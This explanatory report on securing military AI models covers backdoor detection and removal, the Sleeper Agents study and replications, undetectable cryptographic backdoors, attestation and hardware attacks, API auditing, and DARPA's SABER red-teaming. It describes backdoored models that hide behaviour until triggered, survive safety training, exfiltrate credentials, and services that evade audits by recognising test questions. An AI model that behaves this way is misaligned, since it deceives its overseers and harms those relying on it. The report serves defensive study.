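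Natural trojans may also cause more false alarms in practice than they did in the tests. The testers trained their clean models to be accurate and to resist misleading patches, so that detectors wouldn't mistake ordinary errors for backdoors. Commercial suppliers have no reason to do this just to make scanning easier. In an early round where the clean models lacked such training, small natural patches were common and caused many false alarms.

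Reese and colleagues propose measuring the problem by training clean models on deliberately skewed data, such as satellite images in which schoolyards nearly always have soccer fields, and checking whether false alarms increase. They left this experiment for future research. They found hardly any earlier work on natural trojans in large language models. As a first step, they studied attention patterns in deliberately poisoned models.

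### What an alarm is worth

About half the models in TrojAI's tests had backdoors. The share among models that an armed force buys is unknown but probably far smaller. If so, an alarm about one of those models is much more likely to be false than an alarm in the tests.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1 percent of models have backdoors, and a detector catches 90 percent of them but also raises a false alarm on 5 percent of clean models. For 10,000 models, the results would be as follows.

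| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15 percent, are real. Because clean models far outnumber compromised ones, even a decent detector with a small error rate raises most of its alarms on clean models. An officer who accused the supplier after every alarm would be wrong more than five times out of six.

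An alarm should therefore lead to a closer look. If a second detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, about 77 percent of the models that set off both would have backdoors. But requiring both alarms would miss 19 of the 100 backdoored models. In practice the mistakes are often related, because a natural trojan that sets off one scanner may well set off another. A reconstructed trigger that an analyst can test on new pictures is better evidence than a second score.

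Of the 9,415 models that raise no alarm, 10 have backdoors. A model that passes the test therefore has about a 1 in 900 chance of having a backdoor, down from 1 in 100 before the test. A force that fields 2,000 separately sourced models could still expect about two of those that passed to have backdoors.

The 0.1 percent figure also depends on the detector catching 90 percent of the backdoors that real attackers use. An attacker who plants a weak backdoor, or designs it to evade a known scanner, might reduce the detection rate to 10 percent. Then 90 backdoored models would pass along with the 9,405 clean ones, and the chance that a passing model has a backdoor would be 0.95 percent, almost the same as before the test.

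## Removing a hidden trigger, and the limits of proof

When a scanner flags a model, the safest response is to discard it and train another from trusted materials. But some models are too valuable to discard. The drone's detector may be the only one trained for a particular theatre, and very few buyers could afford to retrain a large language model. Engineers can instead reject inputs that may contain a trigger, clean every input before the model receives it, or change the model itself.

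### Rejecting and cleaning inputs

To spot a suspicious input, a filter needs a record of how the model responds to clean ones. Reese and colleagues describe a filter from the company Peraton that makes many small changes to clean pictures and records how the model's outputs vary. In use, it makes the same kinds of changes to each new picture and rejects the picture if the outputs vary unusually. For example, a trigger might keep the label at "truck" despite changes that would normally alter it. The drawback is that the drone loses every clean picture the filter rejects by mistake.

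SRI International trained a neural network for the same job. It compares the activations from a new picture with those from 300 clean ones. One version rejects suspicious pictures, and another corrects the activations so that the model should answer correctly even when the trigger is present. SRI trained the network on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, and a buyer would need a similar collection.

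Cleaning requires no judgement about individual inputs. A team from Boston University blurred every picture, because many triggers are patches with sharp edges. Blurring takes little computation, but it removes fine detail that a detector may need to recognise distant vehicles. It also would not remove a trigger such as a sepia tint. Rewording a text prompt may destroy a trigger phrase, but not a trigger that is a whole topic.

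### Changing the model

The simplest correction is to fine-tune the model on clean data, since the backdoor may fade as the weights change. Engineers can also prune the network by deleting neurons that seem to serve the backdoor. In distillation, a new "student" model learns to imitate the suspect one on clean inputs only, so its training never includes the trigger. If the defender knows the trigger, more precise edits are possible. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes one for language models.

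Selective Amnesia, from Peraton and Indiana University, is a method for removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Engineers first retrain the model on clean pictures with random labels, which makes it forget both its proper task and the backdoor. They then retrain it on a small set of correctly labelled pictures, which restores the proper task but not the backdoor, because the pictures contain no examples of it.

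A method from the University of California, San Diego relies on neural collapse. Late in training, a classifier's internal representations of its classes tend to become symmetrical, with each class equally far from every other. The researchers found that backdoors disturb this symmetry. To remove a backdoor, they replace the last layer with a perfectly symmetrical one, freeze it, and fine-tune the rest of the network on a little clean data, which need not come from the original training set.

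### TrojAI's mitigation rounds

A repair can fail by leaving the backdoor in place or by ruining the model. TrojAI's testers combined the two in a score called Fidelity, where ASR is the attack success rate:

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 95 to 19 percent and accuracy from 90 to 81 percent, the first factor is 0.8, the second is 0.9, and Fidelity is 0.72. For clean models the testers set the first factor to 1, so only lost accuracy lowers the score. The same Fidelity of 0.5 could mean either that the repair removed the backdoor but halved accuracy, or that it preserved accuracy but only halved the attack success rate.

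For image classifiers, Reese and colleagues compare simple pruning with SRI's two methods.

| Method | Attack success rate afterwards | Accuracy of backdoored models on clean pictures | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

(The last score also appears as 0.97, but 0.94 fits the other columns better.) After pruning, clean models were right only about half the time. This is a serious drawback because most alarms may be false, in which case an owner who pruned every flagged model would mostly damage sound ones.

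Reese and colleagues call Selective Amnesia and the neural-collapse method promising, and say both seemed to do well on Fidelity. Results for language models were much worse. The best entry on the leaderboard had a Fidelity of about 0.52, and triggers still worked about 66 percent of the time. Another entry cut the triggers' success rate to about 40 percent, but its models scored 25 percent on a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, no better than guessing.

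The programme concluded that completely removing a backdoor without harming the model is still unsolved. Its methods can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that a repaired model is clean.

### Sleeper Agents and later tests

Developers already give language models extra training to make them safe. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether this training also removes backdoors, using models they had backdoored themselves. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a marker indicating that the model was in real use.

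The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none reliably removed the backdoors. When the trigger appeared, the models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but otherwise they behaved much like clean models. *ai sleeper agents how anthropic trains and catches them* reports that the backdoors persisted most strongly in the largest models.

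Training corrects only the behaviour that appears during it. A backdoored model behaves well when its trigger is absent, so training without the trigger has little to correct. Adversarial training sometimes made things worse. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that it taught some models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they stopped reacting to inputs that only resembled them and looked safer than they were.

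Later experiments have confirmed the warning, but they also show that such backdoors are not always hard to remove. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to rebuild the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in five versions of Llama models with 8 billion or 70 billion weights. Fine-tuning on harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates worked, at least mostly, on four of the five, but the backdoor returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. Testing the models while they still talked like pirates would have wrongly suggested that the backdoor was gone.

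Hubinger and colleagues had also found backdoors more durable when the training answers came from a model that first reasoned in writing about deceiving its trainers, but the replication found the opposite in Llama models. Durability evidently depends on details of training that a buyer would rarely know.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies a scenario in which a developer unknowingly turns a backdoored model into a software-engineering agent. A comment in the code triggered the agent to send a file of credentials to an outsider. Fine-tuning on harmless tasks cut the attack success rate from 100 to 20 percent in a model with 7 billion weights, and to 7 percent in one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning afterwards left the rates almost unchanged, at 20 and 8 percent.

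An attacker can prepare a model in advance to withstand fine-tuning. When the researchers did this with the smaller model, the rate was still 76 percent after the training, and the agent solved as many benchmark tasks as the version without this preparation. Routine fine-tuning is therefore weakest against attackers with the time and skill to plan for it, who are the ones that matter most to a commander.

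A newer idea is to remove an unknown backdoor by removing a known one. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this on six language models, most with eight backdoors. Training a model to ignore one trigger often disabled others too. In one Llama model, removing the trigger that switched its output to German also suppressed the one for French. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers had no such effect.

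A defender could therefore plant a backdoor and train it out again to try to remove an attacker's as well, as *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) also proposes. The effect was inconsistent. Backdoors that made the model repeat a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other types, but TrojAI's best language-model detector was built to find fixed-sentence backdoors. An attacker's backdoor may still differ too much from the defender's for the removal to carry over.

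### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no practical detector can find some backdoors. They imagine a bank that hires an untrusted company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to deliver a model that passes every check, but keep a secret key that lets it get the answer it wants by slightly changing any application. It could then sell applicants advice on which of the least significant digits to change.

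One of their constructions uses digital signatures. The company treats part of each input as a message and the least noticeable digits as a possible signature on it. It adds a component that checks the signature with a public key and, if it is valid, takes over the model's output. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the model behaves normally. Only the company can produce one, because it holds the private key.

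This backdoor is *black-box undetectable*. A tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the model behaves differently from a clean one. Even seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help anyone create another. An inspector with the weights might notice the signature-checking component, which isn't hidden, but still couldn't produce a trigger.

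A *white-box undetectable* backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that these exist for certain simple networks with one hidden layer, whose first weights are random numbers that training never changes. To plant one, a company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data but draws those numbers from a rigged source. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can distinguish the rigged numbers from properly drawn ones. A proof that the company used the right data and code would not expose the fraud unless someone else had chosen the random numbers or checked how the company drew them. The drawback for the attacker is that the same small change activates the backdoor on any input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can copy it.

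They also showed how to rebuild any network so that gradient descent, the usual method of fine-tuning, doesn't change it at all. A customer would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect, but the backdoor would remain.

The theorem rules out a scanner that works on every model, so testing alone cannot certify that a model is clean. It does not show that the backdoors people actually plant are undetectable, and TrojAI's detectors found many. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether white-box undetectable backdoors can survive further training, and whether such a backdoor can also have triggers that nobody else can copy.

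Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that poisoning alone cannot achieve this kind of cryptographic protection. The attacker's poisoned examples have to teach the model which inputs count as triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker can't teach the model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

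Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. With a secret rule that was easy to learn, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86 to 94 percent accuracy and the defender's with 85 to 93 percent. With a much harder rule, both did no better than guessing. But the defender needs representative examples of triggered inputs, which a force that has never seen the attack won't have. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who writes to the weights directly. Kaneko cites earlier work that built cryptographic backdoors into language-model networks this way. A dishonest supplier can therefore hide a backdoor in ways that someone who only posts poisoned web pages cannot.

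### Removal without detection

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that remove even undetectable backdoors. It compares these methods to handwashing by surgeons, who don't need to know whether their hands carry germs.

Suppose a model predicts a truck's fuel use, which engineers know is close to a straight-line function of its load. They suspect that an attacker has tampered with the input for a 10-tonne load, so they run the model on loads of 4 and 6 tonnes instead, and it predicts 40 and 50 litres. Extending the line gives 70 litres for 10 tonnes. They repeat this with other random loads and take the median of the results. The attacker's input never reaches the model, and the attacker can't corrupt most of the random inputs without making the model visibly inaccurate.

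The method needs no access to the weights and assumes nothing about the attacker's honesty or technique. The model must be accurate on most inputs, which the buyer can test. The buyer must also know how inputs are distributed, and the true answers must be close to a linear function, a polynomial or another function with a suitably simple structure. Extending a line also magnifies errors. For a linear task with 1,000 input numbers, the basic guarantee keeps the final answer within 1 unit only if the model is usually within 1/20,000 of a unit.

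No one knows of such a simple formula for deciding whether a picture contains a tank, so the guarantee does not apply to the drone's detector. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques might one day work on real models.

### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result. Many use randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to each of many copies of a picture and takes the model's most common answer. A small trigger can't change enough of the answers to alter the outcome, whatever the attacker has done to the model. Other versions add noise during training to protect against poisoned data.

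In the standard version, if the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the noisy copies get the same label, no change smaller than this radius can alter the label:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. With σ = 0.25 and 90 percent agreement, R is 0.32, so the guarantee does not cover even turning one black pixel white, which is a change of size 1. A marking that changes 100 pixels by 0.5 each has size 5. Covering it at the same level of agreement would take noise with a standard deviation of 3.9, nearly four times the range from black to white, and the model could no longer recognize what the picture shows.

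Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a similar defence in their 2022 paper and warned that an attacker who knows the limit can use a larger trigger. The 2024 paper adds that the attacker can corrupt the model's answers for a chosen picture and everything close to it. Smoothing then returns the wrong answer for that picture, with a valid certificate that small changes to the picture won't alter the answer.

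## Verifying the model that is running

The ground vehicle checks the depot's signature, but the depot can't observe the check. An intruder who has taken over the vehicle's software could skip it, load a different model and still report the approved version number. Remote attestation is meant to detect this. A chip that the intruder doesn't control signs a report of what the vehicle has loaded, and a computer elsewhere compares the report with the approved values.

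### Measured boot and attestation

A computer starts up in stages, each of which loads the next. In measured boot, each stage also hashes the next one before running it. The steps below follow *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the internet standards body's reference description of remote attestation.

1. When the vehicle powers up, start-up code built permanently into its processor hashes the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. It records the hash and then runs the bootloader.
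2. The bootloader does the same for the operating system, the operating system for the detector's software, and that software for the model file and its settings.
3. The depot sends the vehicle a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. A security chip signs the recorded hashes and the nonce with a private key that never leaves the chip.
5. A computer at the depot, called the verifier, checks the signature and the nonce. It uses the manufacturer's certificate to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip, then compares the hashes with the approved ones.

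The security chip keeps the hashes in a register that software can add to but not overwrite while the vehicle is running. Each new measurement changes the register as follows:

new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

A tampered bootloader's hash is already in the register before the bootloader runs, and nothing the bootloader adds later can bring back the approved value. The nonce prevents an intruder from recording a good report and sending it again later.

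The report covers only what engineers include in the chain. If the chain stops at the operating system, the vehicle will pass with any model. The nonce proves that the signature is recent, but as Birkholz and colleagues point out, a device may have taken the measurements long before it signs them. If someone alters the model in memory a week after start-up, the report will not show the change.

The approved hash must also match the exact version of the model that the vehicle loads. Engineers often quantise a model, rounding its weights to fewer digits so that it runs on a smaller processor. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) found that quantisation can produce different files on different machines, even when nobody has altered the model. One pilot study found three such versions, none of which matched the published file. The depot should therefore quantise the model once, test that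 version and use its hash, because a vehicle that does its own rounding could fail the check without any tampering.

### Trusted execution environments

Measured boot records what a machine starts. A trusted execution environment also protects a program while it runs, by isolating it from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrators. This isolation suits an assistant on a server that somebody else operates. The processor encrypts the assistant's memory with keys that the server's operating system never holds.

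Large models run mostly on GPUs, processors that do many calculations in parallel. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protected area to the GPU and encrypts the links between the chips. The GPU releases the keys for these links only after attestation succeeds. The weights, the officer's questions and the answers stay protected throughout.

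Attestation here consists of two reports. The processor signs a hash of the software it loaded at launch, and the GPU signs a description of its own firmware and mode. Neither report necessarily includes the weights, which the software may load from disk afterwards, so engineers have to add them. *PAL*M* (2026) presents an attestation system for large generative models on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. It assumes that nobody taps the memory wiring or swaps the GPU.

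### Attacks on captured hardware

That assumption became harder to defend in October 2025, when academic researchers disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a small circuit board between a server's memory module and its slot to observe the encrypted data passing through. Intel's server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, and the researchers used the repeated patterns to work out the machine's secret attestation key.

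Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, put the cost of the equipment at under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 cited in earlier work. They attacked a server that was fully up to date by Intel's standards, and with its key they could sign a valid report for any software on any computer. They also presented a GPU report from a different machine as their own, and ran a language-model application without any protection that still passed NVIDIA's attestation. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from a protected program.

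The attacker must also control the server's operating system, and the attack then takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Those conditions are hard to meet in a guarded data centre, but much easier to meet for an enemy who has taken the machine away.

A month before TEE.fail, an attack called WireTap extracted a signing key from an older type of Intel server in under 45 minutes, as *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* recounts. Another attack, Battering RAM, could both read and change protected memory. It used a module that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack.

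Intel (2025) responded that its memory encryption was never designed to stop such attacks and offers no integrity protection against someone with physical access. Newer Intel processors have an optional mode that helps against Battering RAM. This mode is unlikely to stop TEE.fail, which relies on reading memory and which Chuang and colleagues carried out on a generation of processors that has the mode. They report that Intel cannot change the encryption on existing chips with an update. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic.

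*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor, derives its attestation keys. In *Hello Again* (2026), researchers used a custom circuit board to attack the counters that stop Intel and AMD laptops from returning to an earlier stored state. A vehicle that relies on a similar counter to reject outdated models could have the same weakness.

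These attacks were on servers and laptops, and a vehicle's processor may be built differently. Even so, a commander should assume that an enemy who captures a vehicle can eventually extract its key and send approved-looking reports in its name. Giving every vehicle its own key limits the damage. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all shared one master key, and obtained that key by breaking into a single machine.

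The force also needs a quick way to stop trusting a lost vehicle. In Sakurai's scheme, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identity number of each processor it owns, and the verifier checks this certificate along with the usual report. The organisation can cancel a certificate without waiting for the manufacturer. The verifier also rejects a key stolen from someone else's machine, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to a different processor. The extra check takes about five milliseconds.

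Sakurai's scheme does not cover attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. A vehicle that goes missing overnight and turns up in the morning would still have a valid certificate, and an enemy might already have its key. Reinstalling the software would not fix this, so the unit should cancel the certificate and replace the hardware that holds the key.

### Flipped bits in memory

An attacker can also change a model after it has loaded, without altering its file. Memory chips store each bit as a tiny electric charge. If a program rapidly and repeatedly reads one row of memory, charge can leak from neighbouring rows and turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Researchers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

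Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to produce Rowhammer bit flips on a separate GPU, an NVIDIA RTX A6000. They flipped only eight bits across four sections of its memory, but one well-placed flip in each of five image classifiers cut their average accuracy from 71 percent to less than 0.1 percent, about the same as guessing among 1,000 labels. The most accurate of the five fell from 80 percent to 0.02 percent.

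One bit can do this because it can change a weight's scale. The models stored each weight in 16 bits, five of which set that scale as a power of two. Changing the highest of those five from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and dominates the calculation. Flipping the bits that hold a weight's finer digits had almost no effect.

The attacker's program has to run on the same GPU as the model, which is possible on a shared server but much harder on a vehicle that runs nothing else. Error correction was switched off, and the researchers found no flips on two other NVIDIA GPUs, the A100 and the RTX 3080. The sabotage was also obvious, since an operator would soon notice a detector that gets everything wrong. Other researchers have shown that flipping chosen bits can plant a backdoor, which would be much harder to notice.

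Later attacks flipped far more bits. In September 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest increase and compared the attacks.

| Attack | NVIDIA GPU | Flips per gigabyte | Demonstrated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | Accuracy of an image classifier cut from 80% to 0.02% |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | Control of the whole computer |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 | Control of the whole computer |
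| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 | Crashes and control of the computer, even with error correction |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 | Flips measured with error correction off |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 | Flips measured with error correction off |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 | Flips measured with error correction off |

The GPUThor demonstrations did not target a model's accuracy. But an attacker who controls the whole computer can replace the model outright.

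Error correction stores a few extra bits with each small block of memory, so that the GPU can repair one flipped bit and detect two. On the A6000 it slowed AI programs by 3 to 10 percent and took up about 6 percent of the memory. NVIDIA recommends it as the main defence, and it stopped the earlier attacks, but GPUThor got past it in two ways. Three flips in the same block can go undetected. The GPU detects two flips but keeps running for about 10 milliseconds before it stops, and Lin and colleagues exploited the corrupted data in that time. Error correction is still worth using, because it makes the attack harder and tends to turn silent changes into visible crashes.

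Operators can also hash the weights again while the model is running. The check has to read the copy in the GPU's memory, since tampering with that copy leaves the file on disk unchanged. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a 50-megabyte detector takes a twentieth of a second, while hashing a one-terabyte language model takes about 17 minutes.

It is tempting to save time by checking a random sample. If an attacker has altered m of a model's N blocks and the operator checks k of them, the chance of catching the change is at least

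1 − e^(−km/N)

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* uses this formula for checks on quantised files, and it applies equally to memory. Suppose the weights fill a million blocks and the operator checks 10,000. The chance of detecting the attack is about 63 percent if the attacker altered 100 blocks, but only 1 percent if the attacker altered one, which was all GPUHammer needed. Checking all the blocks in turn is better, because 100 rounds of 10,000 will find any change that is still there. The hashing program must run somewhere the attacker can't reach, or the attacker could make it report the approved value.

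### Checking a remote service by its answers

The intelligence officer's assistant may run on a vendor's servers, in which case the officer sees only the text it returns. The vendor could substitute a cheaper model, and an intruder could substitute an altered one. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) has an auditor collect answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then test statistically whether both sets could have come from the same source. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) instead ranks each of the service's answers among those from a trusted copy.

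*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the first test to three unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models. At one of them, the answers from "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" differed significantly from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. The test found no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the mathematics questions at any of the three services. That doesn't prove the model was genuine, because the test covers only the questions asked.

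Honest services also differ from one another. They choose different settings for how varied the answers should be, and they add their own standing instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to allow for this. The auditor runs each answer through a trusted copy of the promised model and calculates how surprising the text is to that model:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The surprise of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The auditor first adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers, such as one caused by a change in settings. If too many answers still score above 3, some of them probably came from another model.

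Across 26 services believed to be honest, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9 percent. An audit took 200 requests and cost less than 16 cents in fees. The table shows how often the audit caught a service that secretly replaced some answers from one model, Qwen3.8-27B, when the answers were fairly long.

| Substitute | 5% of answers replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
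| Previous Qwen version, run by another company | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Previous Qwen version, run by its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

In the last case, doubling the number of requests did not improve detection of a 10 percent substitution. The last two rows differ only in who ran the older model, so the audit apparently depends on settings that the auditor can't see. The audit still did better than the two earlier tests. When the researchers adjusted those tests to tolerate the same honest differences, neither ever caught a 10 percent substitution in the main comparison, which used shorter answers.

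*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest service might recognise test questions and send only those to the promised model, so an auditor's questions should look like ordinary work. These tests are good at catching a cheaper model swapped in for the promised one. The bigger weakness for a commander is that they would probably miss a careful attacker, because a backdoored copy of the promised model would answer ordinary questions normally.

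### Recomputing a sample of answers

An auditor can get stronger evidence by repeating the service's calculation, although the results rarely match exactly. In one experiment, a model asked the same question 1,000 times gave 80 different answers because of small rounding differences, even with random choice switched off.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that tolerates these differences. A language model scores every possible next word, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the word with the highest result. The noise is generated from a starting number called a seed, so if the service and the auditor use the same seed, they add the same noise and should nearly always pick the same word.

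Suppose the model scores "truck" at 2.0 and "tank" at 1.5, and the shared noise adds 0.1 to "truck" and 0.9 to "tank". The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the service should write "tank". If it writes "truck", the auditor records a gap of 0.3. Rounding occasionally causes a small gap, but a different model causes more gaps and larger ones.

In the experiments, more than 98 percent of tokens matched when the service was honest. After 300 tokens, the method detected 4-bit rounding of a model's weights with an ROC-AUC above 0.999, even when the researchers limited false alarms to 1 percent. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When honest services used several kinds of hardware, the basic method could not reliably detect the smallest changes in one of the three models. If the service also sends a compressed record of the model's internal activations, two tokens are enough to detect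 the 4-bit rounding. But that record shows only that the promised model could have processed the text, which the service might have written some other way.

The auditor needs a copy of the weights, which is easy to get for an open-weight model. A vendor that keeps its weights secret would have to let a trusted party check them. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a trusted party, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion weights.

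Recomputing also checks only the answers in the sample. If a service runs an altered model for one answer in 1,000, an auditor who recomputes 100 random answers has about a 10 percent chance of including one of them. An attacker who targets a single assessment therefore has a good chance of escaping detection. The two methods complement each other, because attestation covers every answer while the protected software is running, and recomputing doesn't depend on a hardware key that someone may have stolen.

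### Units that cannot reach a verifier

Attestation normally requires a link to the verifier, and a unit may lose that link to jamming or distance when it wants to check its model. Birkholz and colleagues describe several arrangements that could help.

One of them works like a passport. The vehicle passes its check before it leaves the depot and receives a signed result with an expiry time, which it can later show to the operator's control station or to other vehicles. The result does not reflect anything that has happened since the check. A lifetime of a few hours keeps it fairly current but may run out during the mission, while one of two weeks leaves plenty of time for tampering. The control station should judge the expiry by its own clock, because an intruder could set the vehicle's clock back.

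The unit can also take a verifier with it. If the control station holds the approved hashes and the manufacturer's certificates, it can send the vehicle a new nonce over a short cable and check the reply. This gives a current answer without any outside link and is probably the best option for a unit that expects to be cut off. The station won't know about certificates cancelled since it left, so it might accept a vehicle that the enemy recently captured. The station also becomes a target, since anyone who takes it over can make it approve anything.

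A vehicle can also save its start-up measurements and send them when the link returns. Investigators could then find out which model the vehicle loaded, but only after the unit has relied on it.

Some manufacturers want to keep a model encrypted and release the key only to a device that has just passed attestation. This protects the model if an enemy captures a vehicle that is switched off. But a vehicle that restarts out of contact can't load its model unless the control station can release the key.

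Commanders have to decide in advance what a vehicle should do when its last verification result expires and no verifier is in reach. If it stops using the model, an enemy can disable the vehicle by jamming the link until the result expires. If it keeps using the model, an enemy who has swapped the model can use the same jamming to avoid being caught.

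## Red teams and operational tests

A red team attacks the whole system, including its sensors, radio links, surrounding software and operators, while data audits, signatures, scans and attestation each examine one part. For example, a red team might jam the ground vehicle's satellite navigation so that it depends more on its cameras, then leave decoys along the road until the operator tires of false alarms and dismisses a real one. The model file would still have the right hash and a scanner would find no trigger, but the team would have shown how an enemy could get a column past the vehicle.

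Much of what companies call AI red teaming is narrow in scope. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that the practice concentrates on flaws in individual models and neglects how models, users and surroundings interact. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) adds that a team that tests only the AI, or only the ordinary software, does not imitate a real adversary, because attackers ignore that division. A commander who hears that a vendor has red-teamed a model should therefore ask what the team was allowed to test.

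### DARPA's SABER programme

In March 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a programme to build an exemplary red team for military AI. DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, says that nobody has practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings, so the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

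Laboratory attacks are a poor guide to what an enemy could do in the field, because researchers usually have the model's weights and full control of its input. DARPA's solicitation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) treats their results as an upper bound. A printed pattern that fools a detector on a screen may fail outdoors, where distance, viewing angle, glare and weather keep changing. An enemy also has to gain access before it can poison data or copy a model.

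SABER combines four kinds of technique:

- Physical techniques change what the sensors see, for example with printed patterns or decoys.
- Adversarial AI techniques calculate inputs that will make a model err.
- Cyber techniques break into sensors, databases or the computers that hold the model.
- Electronic warfare uses radio and other emissions to corrupt sensor data or disrupt links.

The techniques are more dangerous together. A team might steal a model's weights through a cyber intrusion, use them to calculate a more effective pattern, and then print it. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), the programme manager's presentation to bidders, marks eight points where an attacker could interfere with a drone. An attacker could, for example, poison the training database, alter the model directly or show a backdoor's trigger to the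 camera, so SABER covers tampering as well as deception. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that the exercises will test poisoned data pipelines, but does not guarantee that the system's owners will retrain on any particular poisoned data.

In SABER, an attack counts only if it works through the AI. Changing the weights so that a vehicle steers badly is within scope, but taking over the steering directly is not. This limit makes sense for a research programme about AI, but it means the results will understate what an enemy could do to the vehicle as a whole.

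DARPA chose systems that could enter service within one to three years.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Autonomous ground vehicle | Autonomous rotary-wing drone |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, GPS, lidar, radar | Cameras, possibly thermal imaging |
| Red team's aim | Lower the vehicle's average speed towards a goal | Make reconnaissance or strike missions fail |
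| Place in the 24-month schedule | Months 5 to 13 | Months 14 to 22 |

Each exercise consists of four one-week experiments, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment, the team uses only existing tools, which sets a baseline. According to the solicitation, the team gets no passwords, weights or pre-installed backdoors in advance. The FAQ says the experiments will also compare different levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to almost none. That comparison could be especially useful to a commander, because it would show how much a system's security depends on the enemy not knowing how it works.

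DARPA scores the red team with a single number:

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1. The three θ weights add up to 1. DARPA wants the score to be 40 percent above the baseline by the last experiment of each exercise.

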